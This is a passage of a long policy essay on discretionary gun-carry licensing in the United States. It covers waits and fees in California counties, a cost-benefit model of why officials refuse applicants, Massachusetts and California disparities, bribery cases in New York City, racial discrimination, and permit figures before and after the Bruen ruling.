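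A backlog becomes a weaker excuse the longer it lasts. The California Rifle & Pistol Association and other plaintiffs sued the Los Angeles County Sheriff's Department in December 2023, before anyone in the federal data had applied. The Second Amendment Foundation's page on the suit, *CRPA v. Los Angeles County Sheriff's Department*, quotes the Supreme Court's warning about lengthy wait times. In July 2025 a federal judge let the case continue, except for one state-law claim, according to Hefter and Gao's (2025) case summary, *California Rifle and Pistol Association, Incorporated v. Los Angeles County Sheriffs Department*. By then the department had known for well over a year that its waits might be unlawful.

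### Fees and examinations

Cost can keep people from applying even when an office works quickly. Two gun-rights groups and several residents sued the sheriff of Santa Clara County over high fees, required psychological exams and a demand that applicants disclose political contributions, according to Briefly's *Gun rights groups, residents sue Santa Clara County sheriff*. These are the plaintiffs' claims, and without the fee amounts we cannot tell how many people the fees would have deterred.

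California licenses last only two years, so applicants have to pay some costs repeatedly. If fees, an exam and a course cost $800 for a first license and $400 for each renewal, carrying a gun for ten years would cost $2,400, covering one license and four renewals. That might keep someone on a low wage from ever applying, though a wealthier applicant might still pay.

High fees are less likely than delay to produce a de facto prohibition, since ordinary applicants with enough money still get licenses. Fees are also easier to challenge, because a county has to tell applicants what it charges and a court can compare that with what the checks cost. An applicant who is waiting may not know whether the delay will last another month or another year.

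### Telling obstruction from a lack of staff

An applicant can't tell from a long delay whether the sheriff intends it. For Los Angeles, the most useful missing figure is the total number of licenses the department issued each month, broken down by application date. If the backlog explanation is right, the department should have issued a substantial number of licenses, mostly to people who applied before 2024. If the total was also close to zero, the inherited backlog would explain very little of the delay.

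The order in which an office handles applications also matters. An overworked office that takes them as they arrive makes everyone wait. If retired officers or the sheriff's acquaintances got interviews in weeks while other people waited a year, the office had the capacity to act and was choosing whom to help. The gap between the mean and median waits is a reason to check for favoritism, but doesn't show it by itself.

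Comparisons with other work would also help show whether a lack of staff explains the refusals or delays. Hawaii's police departments handled far more applications to acquire guns than to carry them, so a lack of clerks could hardly explain why they refused carry licenses to private applicants. In Los Angeles, one could compare the waits for new licenses with those for renewals, or with the waits at other California sheriffs' offices that faced a similar surge in applications after 2022. Budget records would show whether the sheriff asked for more staff, and internal messages might show whether anyone welcomed the delay.

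Even a real staff shortage can be partly a choice, because a sheriff decides how many people to assign to licensing. Los Angeles received about 265 new applications a month, or roughly thirteen per working day. If each one took a full day of one employee's time, thirteen employees could have kept up, a small number for the largest sheriff's department in the country. Renewals and the old backlog would have required more. A sheriff might reasonably prefer to put those employees on patrol, but after several years the wait is a result of that preference.

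A shortage of staff explains much less about why California's open-carry licenses go unissued. Correcting the form would take an afternoon, and a county that tells people it will issue no licenses has no backlog to clear. The sheriffs may have had other reasons, such as believing that the state had given them no valid form. Submitting a completed application on the state's form, with the small-print passage marked, would test that explanation.

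## Why officials refuse most applicants and favor a few

A sheriff who grants a carry permit takes a small risk for someone else's benefit. If the permit holder later shoots a stranger, reporters will ask who approved the permit. A sheriff who refuses someone harmless loses very little, perhaps a vote at the next election. This imbalance can lead an honest official with nothing against guns to refuse nearly everyone. It also gives some applicants a reason to look for another way to get a permit.

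### The official's choice

Let *q* be the chance that a permit holder does serious harm with the gun, *L* what that harm would cost the official, and *b* what it costs the official to refuse a harmless applicant. Granting a permit costs the official *qL* on average, and refusing it costs (1 − *q*)*b*. An official who looks only at these costs refuses when

*qL* > (1 − *q*)*b*

Suppose one permit holder in 10,000 does serious harm. In arbitrary units, the official loses 1,000,000 when that happens and 10 when refusing a harmless applicant. The official's average loss is then 100 from granting a permit and about 10 from refusing it, so the official refuses. Suppose also that the permit is worth 500 to the applicant and that the public loses the same 1,000,000 from serious harm, or 100 on average per permit. The permit would do 400 more good than harm, but the official receives none of the applicant's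 500.

Solving the inequality for *q* gives the highest risk the official will accept, *b*/(*L* + *b*), which is about 1 in 100,000 here. The public would be better off granting permits up to a risk of 1 in 2,000. The official refuses every applicant whose risk falls between these two limits. Even a background check that removed nine-tenths of the original risk would not quite be enough, since the official's expected loss would still be 10 from granting the permit and 9.9999 from refusing it.

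The official usually can't tell one ordinary applicant from another, so the calculation gives the same result for all of them. That could explain why refusal rates in places like Hawaii were close to 100 percent rather than, say, 60 percent.

The conclusion depends on *q*, *L* and *b*, which nobody has measured for a real sheriff. If the permit were worth only 50 to the applicant, refusing it would be best for the public too. So the model can explain a pattern of refusals, but it can't show that they were mistakes.

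The cost *L* also depends on the type of permit rule. After Omar Mateen killed 49 people at a nightclub in Orlando, Florida, John Rosenthal, the founder of Stop Handgun Violence, told CommonWealth Beacon that Massachusetts would have denied Mateen a license because its police chiefs have discretion. He was criticizing Florida's law, which lets officials reject applicants only on listed grounds. A chief with discretion who had licensed Mateen could not have blamed the law. This may be why Hawaii's police departments, which refused almost every private applicant for a carry license, readily approved permits to acquire guns, where they had a list of grounds to follow.

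### Regulators who fear public mistakes

Economists and political scientists have studied the same problem in agencies that approve drugs or set electricity prices. Carpenter (2004), in *Protection without Capture*, modeled a drug regulator that guards its reputation for keeping consumers safe. Approving a dangerous drug can permanently damage that reputation, because people have already concluded that the regulator made a bad decision by the time it recalls the drug. The regulator could protect itself by rejecting every drug or reviewing applications forever, but it approves some because patients and companies pressure it when it delays. Their pressure corresponds to *b*.

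In Carpenter's model, the regulator estimates a drug's danger from trial results and approves the drug once the estimate falls below a barrier. The barrier is low at first because waiting brings more information. It rises as there is less left to learn, toward a limit set by the political payoff from approving. For some drugs, the estimate never falls below the barrier. Carpenter calls this "de facto rejection" because the regulator can't formally reject a drug and can only keep reviewing it. The applications pending for a year or more in Los Angeles County look similar from the outside.

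Drug regulators and sheriffs are less comparable in what they gain by waiting. A drug regulator gets more trial results while it waits, but a sheriff learns nothing about an applicant by scheduling the interview eighteen months out. Carpenter's model can justify some delay by a regulator that wants accurate decisions, but it is a poor defense of a queue in which nobody is reviewing the applications.

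His model also explains how favoritism can arise without corruption. A drug's danger depends partly on the company that makes it, and the regulator learns about the company from its earlier applications. Suppose uncertainty about a drug has a variance of 1, and uncertainty about an unknown company adds another 1. The total is then near 1 for a company the regulator knows thoroughly and 2 for a newcomer. The familiar company can expect faster approval even if the two are equally safe, and sometimes even if its safety record is somewhat worse, because the regulator is less uncertain about it.

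Retired police officers may have the same advantage with a sheriff, who has worked with hundreds of officers and knows roughly what to expect from them. A shopkeeper may be just as safe, but the sheriff has less evidence to judge by.

Leaver (2007) argues in *Bureaucratic Minimal Squawk Behavior* that officials try hardest to avoid the mistakes that would become public. The officials in her model want to do a good job and to look competent. Her main example is a regulator that must decide whether to be tough or generous with an electricity company. The company complains loudly when the regulator is wrongly tough and says nothing when it is wrongly generous. Able regulators still use their judgment, but less able ones, who expect to make more mistakes, hide some of them by being generous.

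That is the opposite of what happened with gun permits. But Leaver also shows that the bias reverses if critics publicize only the generous mistakes, and disappears if they publicize both kinds or neither. Gun permits fit the reversed case. A killing by a permit holder is news, and the permit is easy to trace. A mistaken refusal gives critics nothing to report, because no one can show that the applicant would have done no harm.

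Leaver tested her theory on state commissions that regulate electricity companies. If she was right, commissioners with longer terms would worry less about their reputations with future employers and be more willing to challenge a company when its costs fell. If companies were instead bribing their regulators, longer terms would make challenges rarer, because the two sides would have more time to build trust. The data fitted her theory and contradicted the bribery explanation. Lengthening terms from five years to six was associated with about a six-percentage-point higher chance of a review in a given year, and with savings of around $20 a year for the average household.

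No one seems to have run a similar test on sheriffs or police chiefs. Fear of criticism also can't be the whole explanation. In Leaver's model only the less able officials give in to it, but all four of Hawaii's police chiefs refused every private applicant in 2020. A statute also required them to refuse most people.

### Massachusetts police chiefs under one statute

Comparing officials who apply the same law better shows how much depends on the official. Massachusetts let local police chiefs license any "suitable person" with "good reason to fear injury." *Want a gun license in Massachusetts?* (2013), a newspaper report, found that chiefs interpreted those words very differently. Milford, a town of 28,000, had 1,395 licenses to carry, or about 50 per 1,000 residents. Newton, three times as big, had 1,147, or about 14 per 1,000.

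Thomas O'Loughlin, Milford's chief, put no restrictions on licenses. He compared a restricted license to a driver's license that lets people drive only to and from work. Newton would not give first-time applicants an unrestricted license, even if their records were spotless. Edward Aucoin, a lieutenant there, complained of applicants who wanted a license "without having shot a gun in their life." Newton often let license holders carry a concealed gun when their licenses came up for renewal after six years.

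The extremes were further apart, with 7.8 licenses per 1,000 residents in Boston and 272 in Chesterfield, a small town in the west of the state. Police decisions probably don't explain all of this thirty-five-fold gap, because a much larger share of Chesterfield's residents likely wanted a gun license, if only for hunting. Milford and Newton are a fairer comparison, although demand could differ there too.

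Outright refusals were rare in Massachusetts. In December 2013, researchers surveyed the police chiefs of all 351 cities and towns, and 121 replied. The median chief reported two discretionary refusals a year, most often for giving false information or for a history of assault, drug or alcohol abuse, or mental-health problems. The refusal rate from 2010 to 2015 was 1.8 percent, according to state records obtained by CommonWealth Beacon. Monson, the strictest town, refused 121 people and licensed 1,502, while Duxbury refused two and licensed nearly 1,100.

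The refusal rate may understate how hard it is to get a carry license, because it includes applications for a card that is much easier to get and only allows people to own rifles and shotguns. It also leaves out people who never applied because they expected a refusal, as HuffPost noted. Jim Wallace of the Gun Owners Action League, a gun-rights group, said police turned many people away before the state had any record of them. Officials replied that this was too rare to affect the figures, but neither side had a count.

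A more important omission is the restricted license. Cambridge put limits on about 40 percent of its licenses to carry, and Newton routinely limited its own to target shooting and hunting. An applicant who wanted protection could get only a target license, as Robert Nash did in New York, and still count as licensed. This compromise appeals to a cautious chief because giving the applicant some license lowers *b*, and not approving him to carry a gun in the street lowers *L*.

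Massachusetts is still evidence that discretion does not always lead to a ban. About 240,000 people there held unrestricted licenses in 2013, under a statute worded much like the one Hawaii adopted in 1927. The police chiefs who replied to the survey mostly used their discretion against people with a worrying history, which is what defenders of discretion say it is for.

John Camerota, the police chief in Westfield, disliked having to judge applicants. He told CommonWealth Beacon that he sometimes refused people on a "gut feeling" and would prefer the state to handle every license. Yet he refused only about half of 1 percent of nearly 4,700 applications, because he tried to stick to the grounds listed in the statute. Officials who fear blame can protect themselves by refusing everyone, but Camerota's example suggests that they may grant permits freely if the law gives them a list of grounds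 they can point to.

### Three California sheriffs

The California State Auditor's *Concealed Carry Weapon Licenses* (2017) compared the sheriffs of Sacramento, San Diego and Los Angeles counties. All three applied a law that required "good cause" and "good moral character" without defining either. The auditors counted licenses over three fiscal years, from July 2014 to June 2017. They also drew a random sample of 25 approved applications from each office, including ten renewals, and examined 15 of its refusals.

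| | Sacramento | San Diego | Los Angeles |
|---|---|---|---|
| What counted as good cause | A wish for self-defense | A documented special danger, or certain jobs | A documented "clear and present danger" |
| County population, 2017 | 1.5 million | 3.3 million | 10.2 million |
| Active licenses, mid-2017 | 9,130 | 1,281 | 197 |
| Active licenses per 100,000 residents | About 610 | 39 | 2 |
| New licenses in three years | 6,339 | 464 | 66 |
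| Refusals in three years | 654 | 95 | 832 |
| Revocations in three years | 176 | 5 | 0 |

(The totals are approximate. Los Angeles discarded old files after two years, and the auditors did not consider the other two databases fully reliable.)

Sacramento had about 300 times as many licenses per person as Los Angeles under the same statute. The auditors thought the most likely reason was how each sheriff interpreted "good cause." In Sacramento, applicants only had to say they wanted a gun for self-defense. Los Angeles required convincing evidence of a danger that the police could not deal with, that the applicant could not avoid by other means, and that carrying a gun would significantly reduce.

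Overall approval rates again don't show the difference. They were 83 percent in San Diego and 91 percent in Sacramento, but Sacramento had about fifteen times as many licenses per resident.

In Los Angeles, many people who could not meet the sheriff's standard applied anyway because a federal court case, *Peruta v. San Diego*, had for a time suggested that a wish for self-defense was reason enough. The sheriff's department told them it would wait for a final decision. It began processing their applications in June 2016, after the court upheld San Diego's strict standard, and its refusals rose to 548 in the following fiscal year. That figure includes people who ordinarily would not have applied, and whom refusal statistics therefore usually miss.

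Money does not explain why Los Angeles issued so few licenses. Sacramento issued or renewed more than 4,000 a year with one full-time employee and some part-time retirees, using 0.13 percent of its department's spending. This weakens the Los Angeles department's later claim that a backlog explained its year-long waits, although Los Angeles faced many more applicants by then.

### Who got the Los Angeles licenses

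Of the 197 active licenses in Los Angeles, 188 belonged to people connected with law enforcement, such as judges, prosecutors, retired federal agents and former police officers. The department's written policy stated that no job was good cause in itself. But a lieutenant told the auditors that people in these professions qualified because of the nature of their work, and that the department had understood it this way for several sheriffs. (State law exempted retired federal agents from the good-cause test, so the department did not need an excuse for licensing them.)

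The auditors found that the department had followed its own policy in all 15 refusals they examined and in none of the 25 approvals. Twenty-four of the approved files lacked the required evidence of a threat, and ten of those applicants had not described a specific threat. The sample was random, so it is stronger evidence than a list of complaints. If a fifth of all approvals had included the required evidence, there would have been only about a 3 percent chance of finding one or none in a sample of 25.

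Some pairs of similar applications had different outcomes. In February 2017, the department licensed a judge who wrote that he wanted a gun for protection and that he sent defendants to jail every day. A month later, it refused a man who carried large amounts of cash through remote and undesirable areas. In another pair, a judicial officer reported veiled threats and letters from parolees, and the vice president of a neighborhood council reported that someone had told him "you will get what you deserve." Neither man documented the threats, but the department licensed the judicial officer and refused the vice president.

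The department's treatment of other applicants fits poorly with the charitable explanation that it knew judges and prosecutors well and considered them safe, as Carpenter's regulator might. An office worried mainly about harm would have checked criminal history first, but the department licensed two applicants who had left questions about theirs blank, without asking for the answers. It licensed a third who had disclosed a previous conviction and an arrest for drunk driving about six months earlier, and nothing in the file shows that anyone considered either. Even Sacramento, the generous county, normally rejected anyone arrested on any charge in the past five years.

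The favored applicants also had more ways to make a refusal unpleasant. A sheriff's department works with judges and prosecutors every day, so *b* is much higher for refusing one of them than for refusing a stranger. *L* is probably lower, since few people would blame a sheriff for trusting a judge with a gun. In one case, the sheriff's chief of staff passed on word that the sheriff would approve a former federal prosecutor. The staff then stopped asking the applicant for evidence and issued the license.

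Despite all this, the California State Auditor concluded that the differences among the three counties had no apparent bad effect and that the legislature did not need to define good cause. The auditors looked at how many licenses each sheriff issued and revoked, but did not try to measure crime or what happened to people whom the sheriffs refused. They reasonably pointed out that a revocation doesn't prove the original license was a mistake. They said that Los Angeles had treated applicants inequitably, but they recommended that the department follow its policy or rewrite it.

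### Why many rural officials said yes

Urban police in Massachusetts were generally less willing to approve unrestricted licenses than rural police. In the model, rural officials would grant more freely if refusing carried a larger penalty for them. If *b* rises from 10 to 200 in the invented example and nothing else changes, the official approves the same applicant, because the penalty for refusing is now about 200 and the penalty for granting is still 100.

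Rural officials have several reasons to avoid refusing applicants. Rural residents are more likely to own guns, and California sheriffs need their votes. Massachusetts police chiefs aren't elected, but the town officials who employ them answer to the same residents. A rural chief is also more likely to know the applicant, or someone who does. That reduces the uncertainty that counts against strangers, and it is harder to refuse a neighbor.

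Local conditions are another reason, separate from the official's career. San Diego's sheriff told the auditors that people in counties with fewer deputies and more territory may have a greater need for protection, because help takes longer to arrive. A rural sheriff who knows that the nearest deputy is forty minutes away might sincerely find good cause where an urban sheriff would not. Daniel Linskey of the Boston police made the opposite case for a city where people live "on top of each other." A stray bullet is more likely to hit a bystander there.

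Geography does not fully explain the difference. Sacramento County has 1.5 million people, and its sheriff licensed almost anyone with a clean record. Monson, the Massachusetts town with the highest refusal rate, is in the less crowded western half of the state. Officials' personal beliefs about guns must account for some of the difference, but neither the audit nor the Massachusetts figures can separate their effect from that of voter pressure.

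One feature of California's law suggests that officials cared about blame as well as safety. Concealed-carry licenses were valid statewide, so Sacramento's 9,130 license holders could carry their guns in Los Angeles. The Los Angeles sheriff could make sure that his department had not issued those licenses, but he could not keep licensed guns off the county's streets. His refusals must still have reduced the number of licensed guns there, since residents are much more likely than visitors to carry one.

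### What a scarce permit is worth

A permit that everyone can get is worth no more than its fee and the trouble of applying. When an office refuses almost everyone, a permit becomes valuable, and an official with the power to grant one could sell it.

With these invented numbers, granting the permit leaves the official worse off by about 90, the difference between an expected loss of 100 from granting it and a loss of about 10 from refusing. The applicant gains 500. Both are therefore better off if the applicant gives the official something worth between 90 and 500, which could be cash, a campaign donation, a favor between colleagues or the goodwill of a prominent local family. Under a shall-issue rule, a qualified applicant would have no reason to offer the official anything.

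Discretion also makes a corrupt permit hard to detect. When a clerk licenses someone who fails a listed requirement, the file shows the violation. But an official who decides that a donor has "proper cause" is making the same kind of judgment the law requires in every case, so an auditor would have to compare many files to notice a pattern.

### Bribery in New York City

The New York City Police Department's License Division decided who got gun licenses. From at least 2013 to 2016, according to the U.S. Department of Justice, several of its officers took bribes from "expediters," whom applicants paid to help them get licenses. The expediters' clients got licenses quickly, often with little or no checking. Lieutenant Paul Dean knew about the arrangement and approved many of the applications. A federal judge sentenced him to 18 months in prison.

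One of the expediters, Alex Lichtenstein, belonged to a volunteer neighborhood patrol. Federal agents had arrested him in April 2016, and the U.S. Attorney's Office, Southern District of New York (2016), said he had boasted in a recorded conversation of getting 150 gun licenses. He pleaded guilty to paying officers tens of thousands of dollars in cash and received 32 months in prison, a longer sentence than the lieutenant's.

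Robert Espinel worked in the License Division from 2011 to 2016. Prosecutors accused him of taking bribes while he worked there, then retiring and paying other members of the division to speed up permits for his own clients. He pleaded guilty to conspiracy to pay bribes, and Newsday reported that he was sentenced to a year and a day. The division had made permits scarce, so he could charge clients for his knowledge of which officers could make exceptions.

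The officers sold speed as well as approval, and even under a shall-issue rule, an applicant may pay to skip a year-long queue. The missing checks add to the harm, because an applicant with something to hide has more reason to pay than one with a clean record. Bribery may therefore favor the people the licensing law was meant to stop.

It is hard to say how common this was. Lichtenstein's figure of 150 was a boast meant to impress someone, and it covers gun licenses in general, which in New York included licenses to keep a handgun at home. The convictions establish only a minimum for one office over about three years, because both parties to a bribe have good reason to keep quiet. They also don't show that police elsewhere were selling permits. Officials can also make biased decisions for years without anyone paying them, as Leaver's study illustrates.

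### Favors in Santa Clara County

Laurie Smith, the sheriff of Santa Clara County, California, faced a civil corruption trial in 2022 over accusations that she had given concealed-carry licenses to campaign donors and other well-connected people while leaving ordinary people's applications undecided. She resigned shortly before the verdict. In November the jury found her guilty on all six counts, but the only penalty was removal from the office she had already left.

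In this case, ignoring ordinary applications kept licenses scarce without producing refusals that applicants could appeal, and the scarcity made the remaining licenses useful as rewards. The county later demanded that applicants disclose their political contributions, apparently to prevent a repeat, and gun-rights groups have challenged that demand in court. If that was its purpose, the safeguard places another burden on applicants who never gave a sheriff anything.

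Santa Clara and Los Angeles both favored insiders. The Los Angeles audit sampled files at random and found routine favoritism, but no sign that anyone had paid for it. The Santa Clara trial concerned one sheriff whom investigators already suspected, so it is much weaker evidence of what the average California sheriff did, though it is better evidence of motive.

### Race and the power to refuse

In early 1956, soon after someone bombed his house in Montgomery, Alabama, Martin Luther King Jr. applied for a permit to carry a gun. Alabama's version of the Uniform Firearms Act, the model law from which Hawaii also borrowed, offered licenses to suitable people with good reason to fear injury. The local authorities refused King's application, though it is hard to think of an applicant with a better reason.

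King faced the kind of documented, personal danger that need standards are supposed to identify, and he would have fitted easily on the list of deserving cases that Hawaii's attorney general drew up in 2018. His refusal is therefore evidence of a different failure from the one George Young encountered. In the model, *b* explains the refusal. Alabama kept most of its Black residents from voting, so a local official risked almost nothing by refusing King but could have lost the next election by licensing him. When *b* depends on who has political power, a rule that is neutral on paper will favor the people who have that power.

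In *Watson v. Stone* (1941), Florida's supreme court applied the state's law on carrying guns without a license to a man with a pistol in his car. Justice Rivers Buford agreed that the man should go free and wrote that legislators had passed the law to disarm Black laborers. He said it was "never intended to be applied to the white population" and in practice never had been. He guessed that more than 80 percent of white men in rural Florida had broken it.

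Buford is a valuable witness because he was a senior judge describing his own state, with no obvious motive to embarrass it. But he was relying on memory, and his 80 percent was a guess. He was also writing mostly about whom the police arrested, not whose applications the county commissioners refused. Officials can discriminate at either point. If the police never arrest white people for carrying without a license, white people don't need to apply, and we can learn very little about discrimination from the number of refusals.

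Officials can keep discretion over how they treat applicants even after losing the power to refuse them. Michigan adopted a shall-issue law in 2001 but kept its county gun boards until 2015. The boards reviewed applications and could call people in for questioning. Jennifer Carlson, a sociologist who sat in on the hearings, described officials lecturing Black applicants, especially men, about their past conduct before deciding whether to license them. She argued that the hearings were degrading even for people who left with a license. Her observations are good evidence of how officials behaved, but they can't provide refusal rates by race, because the people at a hearing are not a fair sample of all applicants.

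Approval rates by race would be the most direct evidence, but the most informative records on may-issue systems don't include them. Hawaii's annual reports divide carry applicants into security employees and everyone else. The Massachusetts figures are by town, and the California audit sorted license holders in Los Angeles by profession. Without a breakdown by race, it's impossible to tell from these records whether King's treatment was typical of his time, or how much such treatment continued into the 2010s.

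Even a good racial breakdown would not by itself show whether licensing officials discriminated. Sacramento rejected applicants with a recent arrest, whatever the charge. If police arrested Black residents more often for the same conduct, this rule would have excluded more of them even if the licensing officials had no prejudice. In Los Angeles, a preference for judges and prosecutors would have reproduced any racial imbalance in those professions. To find discrimination by licensing officials, a researcher would have to compare applicants with similar records and reasons, much as the auditors compared the judicial officer with the neighborhood council's vice president. Los Angeles destroyed its files on refused applicants after two years, so that comparison is no longer possible for most of the period when it refused nearly everyone.

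## What happened when the discretion was removed

On June 23, 2022, officials in six states lost the power to deny gun-carry permits to people who could not show a special need. A court had already taken that power from the District of Columbia's police chief in 2017. Because the same offices kept handling applications from mostly the same residents, comparing results before and after the change is a better test of the need requirement than comparing counties, although the states soon added new restrictions.

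### What *Bruen* decided

In *New York State Rifle & Pistol Association, Inc. v. Bruen*, the U.S. Supreme Court ruled 6–3 that New York's "proper cause" rule was unconstitutional because it kept law-abiding people with ordinary self-defense needs from carrying guns. Justice Clarence Thomas wrote for the majority that nobody has to show an official a special need before using other constitutional rights, such as free speech.

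The majority left shall-issue licensing in place. In footnote 9, Thomas described acceptable systems as having "narrow, objective, and definite standards," such as a background check or a firearms course. He contrasted them with systems in which an official weighs facts and forms an opinion. The contrast comes from *Cantwell v. Connecticut* (1940), which struck down a law that let an official decide whether a cause was truly religious before its supporters could ask for donations. Thomas also allowed for challenges over long waits and high fees, like those in Los Angeles and Santa Clara counties, because officials can abuse any permit system.

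The line between shall-issue and discretionary licensing is less clear than the footnote suggests, because the majority also counted the three states with discretionary clauses (Connecticut, Delaware and Rhode Island) as shall-issue. A state that wanted to keep some discretion in its licensing could cite those three.

Under the justices' historical test, judges consider whether older laws limited guns in a similar way for similar reasons, and they may not weigh a restriction's benefits against its harms. The justices therefore did not decide whether New York's rule saved lives. Justice Stephen Breyer began his dissent with the number of Americans killed by guns in 2020. He also objected that the majority had ruled without any evidence of how New York's officials used their discretion.

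### Permits before and after

Applications multiplied in New Jersey, Maryland and Hawaii, the three states with the best records. New Jersey's application totals come from a press release by the New Jersey Attorney General's Office, *State Makes “Gun Free Zone” Decals Available to New Jerseyans* (2024), and a news report by DiFilippo, *New Jersey gun-rights advocates target racial disparities in carry permit denials* (2025). Its permit counts come from *New Jersey Permit Data Reveals Just How Bad Things Were* (2026), an article on the gun-rights site Bearing Arms that relays figures from the Asbury Park Press. The Maryland State Police gave Maryland's figures to legislators. Hawaii's figures come from the attorney general's report for 2021 and Perrone's *Licenses To Carry Handguns in Hawai‘i, 2025* (2026).

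| | Period | Applications | Approvals | Refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New Jersey | Before the ruling | About 1,600 (from December 2019) | 667 (in three years) | – |
| New Jersey | After the ruling | Almost 77,000 (to May 2025) | 88,205 (to December 2025) | 400 (to May 2025) |
| Maryland | 2021 | 18,517 | 18,913 | 2,017 |
| Maryland | 2022 | 101,115 | 80,933 | 1,680 |
| Hawaii, private residents | 2021 | 21 | 2 | 19 |
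| Hawaii, private residents | 2025 | 1,994 | 1,968 | 38 |

(An office may decide an application in the year after it arrives, so the rows don't add up exactly. Maryland's figures include renewals.)

New Jersey's early count may be too low, because applicants filed on paper with local police and the state collected the records only afterward. Bearing Arms also treats all 88,205 permits as active. *New Jersey State Police Tight-Lipped Over Retired Police Permits* (2026), an earlier article on the same site, reported just under 64,000 unexpired permits in December 2025, excluding those for retired officers.

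Marylanders reacted within days. The state police received 7,165 permit applications between June 23 and July 11, 2022, up from 1,014 in the same period of 2021, according to The Baltimore Banner. Governor Larry Hogan did not tell the police to suspend the "good and substantial reason" standard until July 5.

The surge also tested the permit office's capacity. In 2022 it received 85,266 new applications, up from 12,189 the year before, according to the Maryland State Police's *Licensing Division Weekly Report*. Monthly overtime in the handgun permit unit rose from 316 hours in June to 1,729 in November. At the end of the year, the oldest undecided application was 54 days old, within the 90-day legal limit. Los Angeles County had received far fewer new applications, about 4,000 in fifteen months, but its median applicant waited more than a year just for the next step.

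That was still a large increase for Los Angeles. The county's sheriff had decided about 300 new applications a year in the three years to mid-2017, and after 2022 the county was receiving more than 3,000 a year.

In New York City, approvals fell at first and rose later. The police approved 56 percent of all gun permit applications in 2021 and 21 percent in 2022, according to a summary by NCJA, a criminal-justice association. Part of the decline was in permits to keep a gun at home. THE CITY (2023), a local news site, reported 352 approvals from 1,841 applications for these permits in 2021, and 86 from 2,266 in 2022. A growing backlog could explain that drop, since an application still pending at the end of the year lowers the approval rate as much as a refusal does. The end of the "proper cause" requirement can't explain it, because the requirement never applied to home permits.

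News 12 (2025) reported that by November 2025 the city had approved more than 17,000 people to carry concealed guns, compared with fewer than 4,000 permit holders before the ruling. Some applicants had to go to court first. Mirel Fisch, a lawyer who had filed petitions for 20 applicants, told NY1 (2025) that the License Division was "simply not acting." Her petitions typically got the division to act, so it probably hadn't been waiting for more evidence about the applicants.

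Hawaii's de facto prohibition remained in place for open-carry licenses, one of the two kinds George Young had requested in 2011. Honolulu's police refused nine applications for them in 2024, and Perrone (2025), in *Licenses To Carry Handguns in Hawai‘i, 2024*, wrote that private citizens "virtually never" get them. A year later, he wrote without qualification that the state's police do not issue them to private citizens.

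### How many people had stayed away

Before the ruling, New Jersey received about 52 applications a month. At that pace, it would have received about 1,800 more by the end of May 2025. It instead received about 75,000 new applications, not counting renewals, or about 40 times as many.

Maryland's need standard also worked mostly by keeping people from applying, so its effect hardly appears in the refusal count. The state refused 2,017 applications in 2021. In 2022 it received about 73,000 more new applications than in 2021, or 36 for each of those refusals. The number of refusals fell after the standard ended.

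Applications increased much more where the old standard had been stricter. New applications rose about sevenfold in Maryland, where police had approved about 90% of the applications they decided in 2021. Monthly applications rose about thirtyfold in New Jersey in the first twenty months. Hawaii, where chiefs had refused nearly every private applicant, had 95 times as many applications in 2025 as in 2021.

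These multiples overstate deterrence in some ways. Maryland's new applications had already doubled between 2019 and 2020, during the pandemic, without any change in the law. Wide publicity about the ruling may have given people the idea of applying. Hawaii counts some people more than once, because residents who want to carry different handguns may need a license for each. Many early applicants had presumably been waiting for years, so the first wave is bigger than normal demand. Hawaii's applications fell by about a quarter between 2024 and 2025.

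The new figures also miss people who are still deterred by other obstacles. Fewer than 1 percent of New Jersey's residents hold a permit, compared with about 3 percent in Delaware and 13 percent in Pennsylvania. Most New Jersey applicants pay $200. Bearing Arms suggested that the fee might explain why Camden, a poor city, had only 278 permits while the richer suburb of Cherry Hill, with a similar population, had nearly three times as many. But the two places differ in many ways besides income.

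### Character tests, references and training

The states replaced the need standard with longer lists of requirements. New York now requires four character references, an interview and 18 hours of training. Maryland requires a firearms course and excludes anyone whose record shows a "propensity for violence or instability," according to the Maryland State Police's *Handgun Wear and Carry Permit*. New Jersey's legislators conceded in *Chapter 131*, passed in December 2022, that requiring particularized need was "no longer legally viable," and they raised fees and added training instead.

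Officials can check whether an applicant took a course, but they have to use judgment to decide whether he lacks "the essential character or temperament necessary to be entrusted with a firearm." Hawaii adopted this test, and New Jersey and New York use very similar wording. It differs from the old need standard because the police have to find something wrong with the applicant, whereas before he had to prove that he was unusual. An ordinary applicant therefore passes by default.

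Hawaii's police gave lack of character or temperament as a reason for refusal 35 times in 2024 and 20 times in 2025. All 20 cases in 2025 came from Honolulu, although the other three counties received 767 applications that year. If those counties had interpreted the phrase as Honolulu did, they would have refused about twelve people on this ground. Most reasons for refusal in 2024 were more mundane, such as a missing affidavit, a missed deadline or an incomplete course.

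Refused applicants in Hawaii can appeal to the police chief and then to a court. Few do, and in 2024 and 2025 the chiefs decided only nine appeals, overturning the refusal in five. People with strong cases are more likely to appeal, so these results can't be used to estimate how many refusals were wrong overall.

DiFilippo described three refusals in New Jersey that applicants later overturned. Police in Paterson refused Mahmoud Ramadan after he had badgered them and the mayor about delays in handling his application. Sharon Palombi was refused in South Toms River because of her past contact with the police as a crime victim. Leonard Mirabal was refused over a long list of driving infractions, but no crimes. Two of the three reasons have no obvious connection with danger, and all three applicants were persistent enough to appeal.

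Since 2022 some states have also published the racial breakdown that earlier records lacked. John Petrolino, a firearms instructor who writes for gun-rights outlets, found that New Jersey police refused Black applicants for subjective reasons at twice the rate of white applicants. Researchers with the nonprofit Rise Against Hate found disparities for Black and Hispanic applicants, and stressed that everyone in the comparison had already passed the screening for a firearm ID card. That rules out some explanations other than bias, though the card and the carry permit have different requirements. New Jersey attributes more than two-thirds of refusals to "public health, safety and welfare" or to unspecified other reasons, so outsiders can't compare the individual cases.

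In 2024 and 2025 together, Honolulu's police refused 14 of 104 applications from Black residents, about 13 percent, and 41 of 672 from white residents, about 6 percent. Perrone, whose tables contain these figures, saw "no striking distinctions" by race in Hawaii's outcomes, but this difference is striking. The numbers are small, one person may account for several applications, and the tables don't break down the reasons for refusal by race, but the difference is still a good reason to look at the 14 files.

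### Permits that are hard to use

Several states also limited where a permit holder could take a gun. Hawaii's Act 52 of 2023 banned guns in fifteen kinds of place, including beaches, parks, banks and restaurants that serve alcohol. It also reversed the default rule for private property. Traditionally, a permit holder may carry a gun into a shop unless the owner objects, but the act required a sign allowing guns or the owner's express permission. California, Maryland, New Jersey and New York adopted similar defaults.

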